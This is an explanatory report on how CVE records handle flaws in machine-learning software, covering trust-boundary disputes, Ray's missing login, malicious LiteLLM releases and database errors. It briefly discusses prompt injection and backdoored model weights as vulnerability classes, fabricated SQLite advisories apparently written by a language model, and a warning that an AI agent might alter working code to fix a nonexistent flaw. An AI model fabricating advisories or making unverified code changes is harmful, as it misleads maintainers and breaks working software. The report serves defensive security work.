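A fairly small model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for each token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of English text, but its intermediate results take up 13.1 gigabytes, over 30,000 times as much. A short prompt can also use a lot of memory if the request is for a very long answer or many answers at once.

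Images can have the same effect on ordinary system memory. A plain white picture of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels compresses to well under a megabyte. Once unpacked, it takes up 300 megabytes at three bytes per pixel, or 1.2 gigabytes if the program converts each value to a four-byte number. Servers therefore limit image size, and the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-116177 was serious because it interfered with such a limit.

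In other cases, a server keeps a little data for each request and never limits the total, so an attacker can fill its memory with many small requests. CWE-770, allocation of resources without limits, covers all these mistakes.

CVE-2026-137657, a resource exhaustion flaw in LMDeploy, was recorded on 26 November 2026. According to OffSeq, it affects versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 and lets an attacker without a login use up the memory of a proxy in LMDeploy. The attacker can't read or change data. VulnCheck scored the flaw 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4. The llama.cpp memory error, by contrast, scored lower under the newer version.

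On 27 November, OffSeq listed no fixed version and no known attacks. Until a fix exists, operators can keep the proxy on a network that only trusted machines can reach. They can also cap its memory so that it doesn't take down other programs on the machine if it fails. Operators shouldn't assume that the release after 0.18.0 is safe unless the developers confirm it.

A login would keep strangers out of a server like this, but a customer with a valid account could still exhaust the memory, even by accident. The server also needs to limit the length of prompts and answers, the number of simultaneous requests and each user's share of memory. Operators have to set some of these limits themselves, because a limit that protects a server with one small GPU would reject ordinary long documents on a larger one.

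## Disagreements over what counts as a vulnerability

Developers of machine-learning software leave some protections to the operator, such as using a closed network or limiting the length of prompts. Maintainers and security researchers often disagree about how much developers may leave to the operator. The argument is usually about the trust boundary, which separates input a project promises to handle safely from input the user must vouch for. For example, a program may run code hidden in a file that the user was supposed to check. Even if they agree on how the program behaves, its maintainers may consider this a documented feature, while a researcher who thinks people can't realistically check such files may consider it a critical flaw.

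### Where four projects draw the line

TensorFlow, PyTorch, llama.cpp and vLLM make the user largely responsible for untrusted models. TensorFlow's developers describe models as programs. PyTorch's developers recommend running models in a sandbox and warn in *SECURITY.md* against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox. vLLM's developers refer readers to PyTorch's policy for advice on models.

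PyTorch's policy has a section on secure use, and PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy* includes the rule that nothing in that section counts as a vulnerability. The developers still accepted CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in `torch.load`, because their documentation had presented the `weights_only=True` setting as safe. Ordinary pickle loading gives an attacker the same power over the machine, but the documentation doesn't present it as safe.

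llama.cpp's position is harder to pin down. According to llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, users should always run untrusted models in an isolated environment, and the dangers of untrusted models are not vulnerabilities. The same policy accepts reports about the `ggml` and `gguf-py` directories, which contain code that reads model files. A memory error triggered by a malicious file could therefore fall on either side of the line.

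The projects differ more over crashes. llama.cpp's developers do not treat denial-of-service bugs in its server as vulnerabilities and ask people to report them as ordinary issues. By contrast, a memory exhaustion flaw in vLLM received an identifier, CVE-2026-116177. vLLM's developers consider common defaults and use cases when they judge severity, according to the project's *Security Policy*. TensorFlow's developers once requested identifiers by the dozen for crashes in individual operations, but by June 2026 the project's policy included guidelines on what counts as a vulnerability.

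Projects differ on whether flaws in internal network services, which connect machines working on the same job, count as vulnerabilities. PyTorch's developers intend its distributed features for internal communication only, and their policy excludes use on untrusted networks. That part of the policy was in place by 1 October 2024, when a Debian developer cited it. The vLLM project, however, treated unsafe messages on its connection to Mooncake as critical vulnerabilities in two 2025 advisories.

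llama.cpp has changed its policy on network services at least twice. On 22 April 2025 Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, told users not to run two of its components on untrusted networks. One was the main server, `llama-server`. The other was the RPC server, which lets several machines share a model's calculations.

In January 2026, the developer ngxson (2026) proposed in *security* to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", and the project that maintains `llama-server` adopted the change on the 11th. ngxson argued that the policy should cover `llama-server` only when it is deployed on a public network. The policy now excludes the router, for instance, which the developers built mainly for people who use the server as a desktop application. The developers still advise users not to expose `llama-server` to an untrusted network,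 even though they accept vulnerability reports about that use.

A warning in a project's policy doesn't always prevent a flaw from getting a CVE identifier either. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes missing bounds checks in llama.cpp's RPC code before build b8492. The flaw became public in April 2026, a year after Gerganov's warning.

### Two functions that load pickle files

NumPy, the array library that much of Python's scientific software is built on, uses pickle to save arrays of Python objects, so a malicious file opened with `numpy.load` could run code. MITRE published CVE-2019-6446 for this behaviour on 16 January 2019. It marked the record as disputed on 25 February, according to the history in NVD's *CVE-2019-6446*.

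MITRE's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) quotes critics who argue that loading object arrays from trusted, authenticated sources can be legitimate. According to Debian's *CVE-2019-6446*, NumPy's developers held that the function worked as intended and that they had documented it. The case for calling it a vulnerability is that most people think of an array file as a table of numbers and have little reason to expect it to run code.

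The databases disagree about which version of NumPy fixed the problem. Debian chose 1.10.4, because by then users could switch pickle off. The CVE record, revised in July 2025, covers versions before 1.16.3, the release in which NumPy's developers switched it off by default. Users of the older release had to know about the option and switch pickle off themselves to be safe.

CVE-2020-13092 concerns scikit-learn, a library of standard machine-learning methods, and `joblib.load`, a function many people use to unpickle saved scikit-learn models. MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) records the objection that the documentation already calls the function unsafe, so using it securely is the user's responsibility. `joblib` is also a separate package, which weakens the case for blaming scikit-learn.

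Debian's *CVE-2020-13092* still lists scikit-learn 1.9.0 as vulnerable, with no fix and an urgency of "unimportant". OSV's *PYSEC-2020-107* (2020) gives 0.23.1 as the fixed version, probably because the description covers versions "through 0.23.0" and 0.23.1 was the next release. Upgrading to 0.23.1 would clear the alert, but loading a model file would still run any code hidden in it.

NumPy's record was more useful than scikit-learn's. Most NumPy files contain only numbers, so a safer default caused users little trouble, and the developers adopted one. A saved scikit-learn model is a Python object, so refusing to load such objects by default would have broken the feature for nearly everyone. OSV's copies of both records have severity vectors that produce a score of 9.8. These vectors assume that an attack needs no action by a user, but both attacks require someone to open a file.

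### Functions sent between training machines

PyTorch's `torch.distributed.rpc` framework lets one machine in a training job run a function on another. huntr published CVE-2024-5480 on 6 June 2024. According to the description preserved in NVD's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), the framework did not check which functions a worker machine could send, so a hostile worker could take over the machine coordinating the training and perhaps steal data.

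PyTorch's developers replied that people should use these features only in a trusted environment. Their argument is strong when one team controls every machine, because the framework is meant to run functions sent by other machines. It is weaker on a shared cluster, where taking over one worker should not give an attacker the rest of the cluster.

The record's details were also doubtful. Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, reported the flaw to Debian's PyTorch packagers as "grave" on 11 June but could not find a fix in version 2.2.2, supposedly the fixed version. He advised them, "do not trust CVE descriptions". On 1 October he closed the report as a "non-issue" and hoped the record would be rejected. huntr rejected it the next day.

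Fedora's packager reached the same result for a different reason, closing *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* (Benatto, 2024) because Fedora's package did not include the distributed features.

Two similar records followed:

| Identifier | Published by | Publication date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | huntr | 6 June 2024 | Rejected on 2 October 2024 |
| CVE-2024-48063 | MITRE | 29 October 2024 | Still published, marked disputed |
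| CVE-2024-7804 | huntr | 20 March 2025 | Rejected on 1 April 2025 |

All three records concern unsafe deserialisation or function calls in PyTorch's distributed features. OSV's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) reproduces the objection that this is "intended behavior in PyTorch distributed computing", essentially the same argument that succeeded against the other two. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* reports that GitHub withdrew its advisory for CVE-2024-7804 on the grounds that it describes "known functionality of PyTorch". The different outcomes therefore probably reflect which organisation owned each record more than any difference in the software.

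### Ray's missing login

Ray spreads Python programs across a cluster of machines. Its users include Netflix, Uber and OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*. People submit jobs to Ray over a network, and Ray runs the code in them. In the versions the security company Bishop Fox examined in 2023, anyone who could reach Ray over the network could submit a job without logging in.

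Bishop Fox reported this as a flaw, now listed as CVE-2023-48022. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox reasoned that an attacker could obtain the data and scripts in a cluster and, on a cloud service, might also find credentials with high privileges.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other reported flaws but called the missing login a design decision. In its view, Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so operators have to keep outsiders off the network, and Ray is meant to run code for anyone allowed inside. Anyscale still agreed that a login would be useful as a second layer of defence and planned to add one.

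Attackers exploited the issue while its status was still disputed. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first exploitation to September 2023, two months before the CVE record appeared. In March 2024, Oligo Security described a continuing campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo warned that attackers could reach sensitive data and hijack computing power, TechTarget reported. Attackers later used compromised clusters to build a self-spreading botnet, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933* (2023).

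Anyscale released tooling to help operators check their clusters, and Ray 2.52.0 added an option to require a token, which was off by default. On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck published a new record, CVE-2025-34351, for that default. Six days later it withdrew the record at the request of MITRE, which oversees VulnCheck's work as CNA. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the record was withdrawn because the problem was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the record conflicted with the one from 2023.

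The conflict with an existing record would have been enough on its own. The appeal to the vendor's security model is harder to reconcile with the CVE Program's rule that an insecure default can be a vulnerability even if the developers chose it deliberately. If the vendor's model is decisive, a vendor can largely avoid that rule by writing the insecure default into the model.

The 2023 record has not been withdrawn, and its description includes Anyscale's objection. But OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that relied on this list would not flag 2.9.0 or 2.52.0, although both accept jobs without a login by default.

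### Is a warning in the documentation enough?

Anyscale had documented that Ray should run in a strictly controlled network, but some operators exposed it, perhaps because they never read the warning or misconfigured a firewall. The attacks are good evidence that documentation alone did not protect a widely used product.

Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services that were open to the internet and found that 45.6%, or about 28,800, had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than 70% of these flaws were rated high or critical. Three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services.

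According to these figures, many operators run exposed services without installing fixes, so expecting them all to follow a security guide would be optimistic. The evidence is indirect, however, because the flaws were mostly ones that developers had acknowledged, not documented features. The researchers also looked only at services that were already public, so the share among all installations may be much lower.

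Documentation can also show an insecure setup. LMCache's Kubernetes example opened the server to other machines, so an operator who did the same was following the developers' example.

A warning is easiest to defend when any safer default would break the function, as with `joblib.load`. The defence is weaker for Ray. Requiring a token would have inconvenienced existing users, but they could still have run their jobs. The token would also have helped on a private network, where an attacker may already have access through another program.

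Not every dangerous feature is a vulnerability. If each one received an identifier, databases would contain thousands of entries that no upgrade could clear, and operators would learn to ignore the entries. But once attackers have repeatedly exploited a default, having documented the risk is a poor reason to keep it.

### When a model, a training set or a prompt can qualify

The same question arises for AI systems, where developers have often not written down what a model must refuse to do. The CVE Program has no separate definition of a vulnerability for AI, so CNAs apply the usual test of whether a security policy was violated. The programme's AI working group dates from August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering unsafe model loading and prompt injection. When the board discussed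 the draft, members wanted more precise guidance on separating vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, according to the CVE Program's minutes.

In practice, the part of the system at fault makes a large difference:

- A model that gives a wrong or offensive answer will rarely qualify, because usually nobody can name a security policy that the answer violates.
- Poisoned training data has a better case when it produces a particular weight file with a hidden trigger, the one exception that NVIDIA accepts. A general suspicion that some dataset contains bad material gives users nothing definite to replace.
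- A prompt injection can qualify when a program lets the injected text cross a security boundary, for example by running a command. The record then names the program. MITRE has a weakness type for faulty prompt construction, but its CWE guidance tells analysts to make sure that the mistake really occurs while the program builds the prompt.

Some security companies think this leaves too much out. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems slows repairs. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* points out that attacks on models can stay hidden for long periods because conventional tools rely on predictable behaviour. Both companies identify a real gap, but a CVE record would help only if it identified a product to change, which it could not do for many weaknesses of models.

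The CVE Program is more definite about ordinary software in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a plan for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. The pilot will run for six months before a review. The CVE Program tells participants not to assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach a flaw only in an installation that is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance".

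This instruction will exclude many reports about obscure functions that outsiders cannot reach. But the word "or" gives great weight to the maintainers' trust boundary. Anyscale does not support Ray clusters that strangers can reach, so a participant who followed the instruction literally would have assigned no identifier to Ray's missing login, even while attackers were exploiting it. The pilot's other suggested question, whether developers should have exposed the function in the default configuration, suits a case like Ray better.

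Security policies are also beginning to guide AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that files such as `security.md` can give these tools the context they need to produce better findings. A tool that reads llama.cpp's exclusions could save the project's maintainers many unwanted reports, but it could also fail to report a dangerous default because the policy excludes it.

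### What "disputed" and "rejected" do

A disputed record stays on the CVE list with a "disputed" tag, and its description usually includes a note with the objection. A rejected record keeps only its identifier, and a short notice replaces the description. The NVD leaves rejected records out of its default search results. Other databases may keep the old text. For example, OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) has a withdrawal date but still describes the supposed PyTorch flaw in full.

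Neither label reliably reaches the person who reads an alert.

| Record | CVE status | Where it appeared | What a reader saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Disputed | OSV | A flag for the dispute beside a score of 9.8 |
| scikit-learn, CVE-2020-13092 | Disputed | Safety | The objection, with advice to update |
| scikit-learn, CVE-2020-13092 | Disputed | Rapid7 | The objection, with no fix offered |
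| PyTorch, CVE-2024-5480 | Rejected | Black Duck | A high-risk alert |
| PyTorch, CVE-2024-7804 | Rejected | Corgea | A withdrawal notice under a critical score of 9.8 |

Safety's *PyPI* (2022) advises updating scikit-learn, which doesn't help because newer versions behave the same way. Rapid7's *Debian* (2025) is more accurate but lists no fix for the operator to install.

In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user had upgraded from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 to clear an alert from Black Duck, a commercial scanner, but the alert remained. Black Duck listed the flaw under its own number, so the rejection of the CVE record did not remove Black Duck's entry. A PyTorch developer recognised the rejected record and pointed to the security policy. The user passed this on to the team that ran the scanner, and the team removed the alert.

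OSV flags disputes in `database_specific`, a field that scanners don't have to read. The flag appears on the Ray record and on CVE-2024-48063, but the April 2026 copies of OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) and OSV's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) lacked it. A person could still learn of the dispute from the objections in their descriptions, but a program probably could not.

CVE board members disagreed in October 2025 about how to handle records that stay disputed forever. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to publish both sides and let users decide based on how they run the software. For the Ray library, publishing both sides is the better choice because the risk depends on the operator's network. But this works only if scanners show the objection along with the score, and the board's plan to list open disputes would not change what scanners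 display.

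## What the databases leave out or get wrong

If a flaw has no record in the databases, a scanner that relies on them doesn't report it, and the user's software looks safe. Scanners can also raise false alarms when a record names the wrong versions or the wrong package, or describes a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Security discussions without a CVE identifier

Developers discuss security problems far more often than they request CVE identifiers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and from the GitHub projects that its models link to. A search for words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE" found only about 24,000 posts, so the researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise security discussions that lack those words. This brought the total to 312,868 security discussions,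 of which 320, or about 0.1%, were linked to a CVE identifier.

A discussion is not a vulnerability, so the CVE list is not necessarily missing 99.9% of the flaws. When Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 13.3% of the posts had nothing to do with a security problem. The other 753 posts met a broad definition of a security problem that included accidental failures. The most common category, found in about a third of them, was incompatibility between pieces of software. In one such post, a program crashed because it didn't recognise a file type. That bug is useful to an attacker only if an outsider can cause the crash.

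Many posts can also be about the same event. After attackers put hidden cryptocurrency miners into releases of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, users of several other projects started separate discussions about it. Other posts are about settings an operator chose. In a discussion about the image generator ComfyUI, someone warned that a network option had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign CVE identifiers (CNAs) not to treat a well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it.

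Some of the posts probably describe flaws that deserve a record. About 23% of the sample concerned code execution, and unsafe deserialisation came up 85 times. But these figures may not represent all 312,868 posts, because the researchers sampled the two sites about equally even though GitHub supplied 97% of the posts.

### How long flaws stay unpublished

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open-source language models. The code used 482 Python packages, which had 890 vulnerabilities listed in the database of the security company Snyk. Half of these had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months.

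The interval runs from the release of the earliest affected version to public disclosure on Snyk, so it does not measure how long anyone knew about a flaw without disclosing it. Suppose a package release introduces a flaw in January 2020, a researcher finds it in August 2024, and the maintainers fix and announce it a month later. The flaw counts as undisclosed for 56 months, although the maintainers acted promptly.

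The start of the interval is also uncertain because some advisories list every version before the fix as affected, even if nobody has checked when the vulnerability first appeared. The interval then begins with the package's first release and may be years too long.

Three packages account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities: TensorFlow, the web framework Django, and Ansible, a tool for administering servers. The median is therefore weak evidence about vLLM or LangChain. Liu and colleagues compare it with the median of 39 months that an earlier study found for Python packages in general, and suggest that packages used by language models receive less scrutiny. This is doubtful for TensorFlow, which several research groups tested intensively. The age of the three packages could explain much of the difference.

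The study gives good reason not to treat a short list of advisories as a sign of safety. If flaws in newer libraries take even half as long to surface as those in the study, many of the flaws introduced since 2024 are still unpublished. AI-assisted searches may shorten that time, but the study is too early to show such an effect.

Liu and colleagues also checked which package versions the models' own code specified. Of the 33 repositories that listed their requirements, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The code for StarCoder, a model that writes programs, required exactly version 4.28.1 of the transformers library, which had known vulnerabilities. Searching the databases for StarCoder would not reveal this, because the vulnerabilities are recorded under transformers.

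The figure of 25 probably overstates the danger. A repository that accepts "version 4.0 or later" counts as vulnerable if any version in that range is flawed, though a new installation normally gets the newest one. The repository's code may also never call the flawed function. But few maintainers seemed to be watching for such problems, since only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability.

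### Fixes without an advisory

Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the 890 vulnerabilities before disclosure. Another 28% received a fix afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days, and the remaining 3.1% never did. The study included only flaws with a public entry. Other flaws never get one because a developer fixes the code and mentions the fix only in the release notes, or not at all.

The CVE rules do little to prevent vulnerabilities from going unrecorded. They bind CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organizations that assign CVE identifiers, and a project that is not a CNA has no duty to request one. A CNA also may not assign an identifier to a flaw that it expects to stay private.

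Some security companies look for security fixes that have no CVE identifier and assign their own. Safety CLI, a commercial scanner with its own database, lists two LiteLLM flaws under identifiers that begin with PVE. One exposed a security token, and the other let a user make updates that only another user should have been able to make. A tool that recognises only CVE identifiers would miss both flaws.

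If the databases don't record a vulnerability, users who upgrade only when a scanner alerts them may keep the flawed version for years, while those who upgrade regularly get the fix without knowing it.

### Copied code and hidden components

When flawed code has been copied into other projects, the databases may record the flaw only in the original. A record needs to name just one affected product, and nobody is required to search for copies. Oligo Security's researchers found the unsafe message handlers in several inference servers only because they searched for them.

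Many Python packages include precompiled C or C++ libraries, which don't appear in a list of installed packages. For example, LiteLLM uses the Python package `cryptography`, which includes a compiled copy of OpenSSL, a C library for encryption. A LiteLLM user could therefore have the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2024-6119 without OpenSSL appearing in their list of Python packages.

`llama-cpp-python`, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, poses the same problem because it includes a copy of llama.cpp but has its own version numbers. If an advisory gives b12658 as the first fixed build of llama.cpp, someone who knows only the version of the Python package can't tell from the advisory alone whether their copy is fixed. Somebody has to work out which release of the package contains which build before a scanner can raise an alert.

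### Malicious releases

On 21 October 2026, attackers got a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, onto PyPI. LiteLLM confirmed that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" it, so a valid signature was no protection. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have helped either, because the attackers added their files while the pipeline was building or uploading the package. The malicious code stole passwords and keys and could fetch further programs. It ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

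| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 11:39 | The release appears on PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | The security company Socket flags it |
| 21 October, 13:23 | The release is no longer on PyPI |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM's container images are clean again |
| 29 October, 14:14 | OSV.dev's malware entry takes in a report on the release |

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* (Alum, 2026) gives the times for 21 October and an estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be quite different, because automated build systems often download the same package many times.

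The CVE list covers such cases unevenly. Its rules forbid CNAs from treating general-purpose malware as a vulnerability. If someone has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious, a CNA may assign an identifier but doesn't have to. Some do, and 555 records have the label "embedded malicious code", according to the CWE page for it. One covers Rank Math SEO PRO, a WordPress plugin that attackers compromised less than a week before LiteLLM was compromised.

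Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, in March. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) lists no CVE identifier for the attack, which had four other identifiers, including Snyk's own. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) cites two more, GitHub's advisory and PYSEC-2026-2 in the Python database. The fourth, on OSV.dev, begins with MAL and comes from a collection of malicious packages that OpenSSF maintains.

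OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) now covers the October release as well, but the entry still has its publication date of 24 March. This doesn't matter to a scanner, which needs only the list of bad versions, but a security team that dealt with the entry in the spring and marked it as closed could easily overlook the second attack.

The entry also contradicts itself. Its main description explains what the malicious code in 1.107.0 does, but the entry also reproduces an automated analysis by Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, that found no code in the release that steals secrets. LiteLLM has confirmed that the release was malicious, so the main description is correct.

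A list of affected versions works less well for malware than for ordinary flaws. Upgrading removes an ordinary flaw, but a machine that had LiteLLM 1.107.0 for an hour on 21 October and now has another version will pass a version check even though the attackers may still have its keys. According to Alum, removing the package also left some of the malicious files in place. OSV's entry advises people to treat any machine that had the release as compromised and to replace its passwords and keys. To follow that advice, an operator needs a history of what each machine installed, which a scan of current versions doesn't provide.

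### Wrong versions and wrong packages

Even when a record exists, its version range may be wrong. CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaffer list versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as fixed. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* also lists 1.83.7 as affected, yet recommends upgrading to "1.83.7 or later". Somebody probably turned "before 1.83.7" into "1.83.7 and below". This mistake causes only a false alarm, but leaving out 1.83.6 would hide a vulnerable installation.

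A description can also mention far fewer versions than the affected range covers, as with MLflow's CVE-2024-3848. DepScope, a site that republishes OSV data, describes LiteLLM's older request-forgery flaw as existing in version 1.38.10, but its version field covers everything before 1.44.8. Someone running version 1.40 who reads the description may wrongly think they are safe, while a scanner that uses the range will raise an alert.

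Errors about the package can be worse, because a scanner may never compare the versions. The entry that listed PyTorch's placeholder package instead of `torch` was useless to almost every PyTorch user. Safety CLI's list for LiteLLM has a milder problem. It includes CVE-2024-6119, the OpenSSL flaw, and CVE-2024-22020, a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Listing them helps users who can remove them by upgrading LiteLLM, but anyone who read the list as a record of mistakes by LiteLLM's developers would blame those developers for other people's code.

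Sources can give different CVE numbers for the same advisory. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixed a flaw that, under certain conditions, let outsiders reach management functions without logging in. LiteLLM's notice links GitHub's advisory for the flaw, GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w, to CVE-2026-48710, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* links it to CVE-2026-49468. The flaw involved how Starlette, a web framework, works out the address of a request, so one of the numbers may belong to a related flaw in Starlette. A team that tracks only one number could miss an entry.

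Duplicate records often arise when a finder sends one report to two CNAs. The CVE rules advise CNAs to ask whether the finder has already requested an identifier elsewhere. If two records describe the same flaw, the CNA can merge them but must then reject the redundant one.

These examples show how records can be wrong, but they don't establish how often this happens. To measure the error rate for Python packages, researchers would have to take a random sample of advisories and test many releases of each package for the flaw. Comparing databases takes much less work, but it finds only errors on which the databases disagree, so it misses those that one database copied from another.

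### Invented vulnerabilities

In July 2026, dozens of advisories appeared in a new GitHub repository, many of them for SQLite, a small database engine that comes with Python. Several received CVE records with high or critical scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog's researchers tested six of them. They compared each claim with SQLite's source code, compiled the official releases, and ran the advisories' test inputs with AddressSanitizer. None of the inputs caused a memory error.

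| Identifier | Score | Claim | What JFrog found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | A memory error in a certain function of version 3.41.0 | SQLite's developers added the function in 2025, long after that version |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | A flaw that version 3.51.3 fixed | The file in question had not changed since 3.51.2 |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Mistakes on lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines |

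JFrog then audited 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and concluded that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, though nobody had verified the details in its record. This error rate applies to one bad source and can't be generalized to the whole CVE list.

Berger thinks a language model wrote the advisories. An AI-text detector also classified them as machine-written, but such detectors make mistakes. The invented functions and line numbers in the advisories are better evidence, and they discredit the advisories regardless of who wrote them.

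JFrog published its findings on 30 July. The next day MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. If so, the one real bug may have lost its identifier too. The false records had already spread by then. Red Hat had scored CVE-2026-51302, which described a nonexistent flaw, at 10.0 and a day later lowered the score to 7.6, which is still high.

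Berger partly blames the decline of NIST's enrichment. Full enrichment might have helped, since a careful analyst could have noticed the contradictions, but NIST's staff never tested the software. Coopersmith gives a more convincing explanation. MITRE and most other CNAs that handle other people's software take reports on trust, because they often lack the money or equipment to reproduce them.

The CVE rules also make it easier for a plausible but invented vulnerability to get an identifier. A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but should assign an identifier if it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort. CNAs are normally supposed to try to notify the software's maker, who could spot a fake quickly. But a CNA of last resort such as MITRE, which handles software that no other CNA covers, may skip this step if the maker isn't a CNA. The first rule is meant to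 keep real flaws from going unnumbered, and the second to keep an overloaded organisation working.

SQLite is not a machine-learning library, but the same CNAs and databases handle flaws in PyTorch and vLLM. False records can waste people's time, and Berger warns that an AI agent asked to repair a falsely reported flaw might search for the missing function and then change working code.

Berger suggests several signs that a vulnerability record may be false, including that the project's own security page doesn't list the flaw and that the record doesn't link to a code change. These signs suit SQLite, whose developers keep a careful list of vulnerabilities. They would have been misleading for LMCache in October, when a real critical flaw went days without a project advisory or a fix. A better test is to check whether the functions and lines named in a record exist in the affected version, which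 anyone with the source code can do in a few minutes.

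## What a count of advisories can measure

Even an accurate count of a library's advisories, with every false record removed, every duplicate merged and every version range corrected, wouldn't show how secure the library is. The count depends on how hard people looked for flaws and what they chose to publish, as well as on the code.

### Flaws present, found, published and exploited

A count of advisories measures only the published flaws in a library. Every large library contains an unknown number of flaws. People find some of them, and maintainers and CNAs publish some of those. Attackers exploit a few flaws, sometimes before anyone else knows about them.

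Suppose libraries A and B do the same job. Several research groups have searched A for vulnerabilities for years, while hardly anyone has looked at B.

| | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present at the start | 40 | 100 |
| Flaws found and fixed | 30 | 10 |
| Advisories published | 27 | 5 |
| Flaws still present | 10 | 90 |

Library A has more than five times as many advisories as the other library, but it started with fewer flaws and now has a ninth as many. Someone who chose the library with fewer advisories would therefore get the more dangerous one.

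The relationship is a simple product:

advisories = *F* × *s* × *p*

Here *F* is the number of flaws present at the start, *s* is the share that people find, and *p* is the share of the flaws found that receive an advisory. The number of advisories is the product *Fsp*, which for library A is 40 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 27. A library with 270 flaws would also have 27 advisories if people found a fifth of the flaws and published advisories for half of the ones they found. The databases contain only the product, so a reader can't work out *F* without knowing *s* and *p*.

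Two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of *F*. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 30. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation from public records, which usually don't show that several people reported the same flaw.

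### Selection and publication bias

Steven Christey and Brian Martin criticised vulnerability statistics in *Buying Into the Bias*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2013. Christey had helped propose the CVE list, and Martin had worked on another vulnerability database, OSVDB. They described selection bias, which affects what researchers look for, and publication bias, which affects what becomes public. They also warned about differences in how databases split or merge similar flaws, and about mistakes in analysing them.

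Selection bias is strong in machine-learning software because researchers choose what to examine based on money, fame and their own skills. The bug bounty platform huntr pays for flaws in particular projects. Fuzzers are good at making compiled code crash, while people who read Python code more easily notice unchecked file paths, so the kinds of flaws in the databases depend on which methods researchers use.

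Which flaws get published depends largely on the project. llama.cpp's developers don't treat crashes of its server as vulnerabilities, but TensorFlow's developers used to request an identifier for each crash in an individual operation. Companies that run software for their customers may fix a flaw without publishing anything.

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, provide a good test of publication bias because they looked for fixes as well as CVE records. They searched for words such as "overflow" and "crash" in the code changes of five frameworks up to 10 January 2023, including OpenCV (an image-processing library) and Caffe (an older neural-network framework). Two researchers read the matches and decided which repaired a vulnerability.

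| Framework | CVE records in the NVD | Vulnerabilities counted by Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 |

TensorFlow had 407 times as many CVE records as PyTorch, but only about ten times as many vulnerabilities in the wider count. Most of the difference in CVE records therefore came from how often each library's vulnerabilities were published as CVEs.

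The remaining tenfold gap is also doubtful. Lai and colleagues refined their search terms by testing them on TensorFlow's advisories, so the search probably worked best on the wording TensorFlow's developers use. TensorFlow also had nearly twice as much C and C++ code as PyTorch. Many of the 3,049 vulnerabilities in the table may be ordinary bugs that no outsider could exploit.

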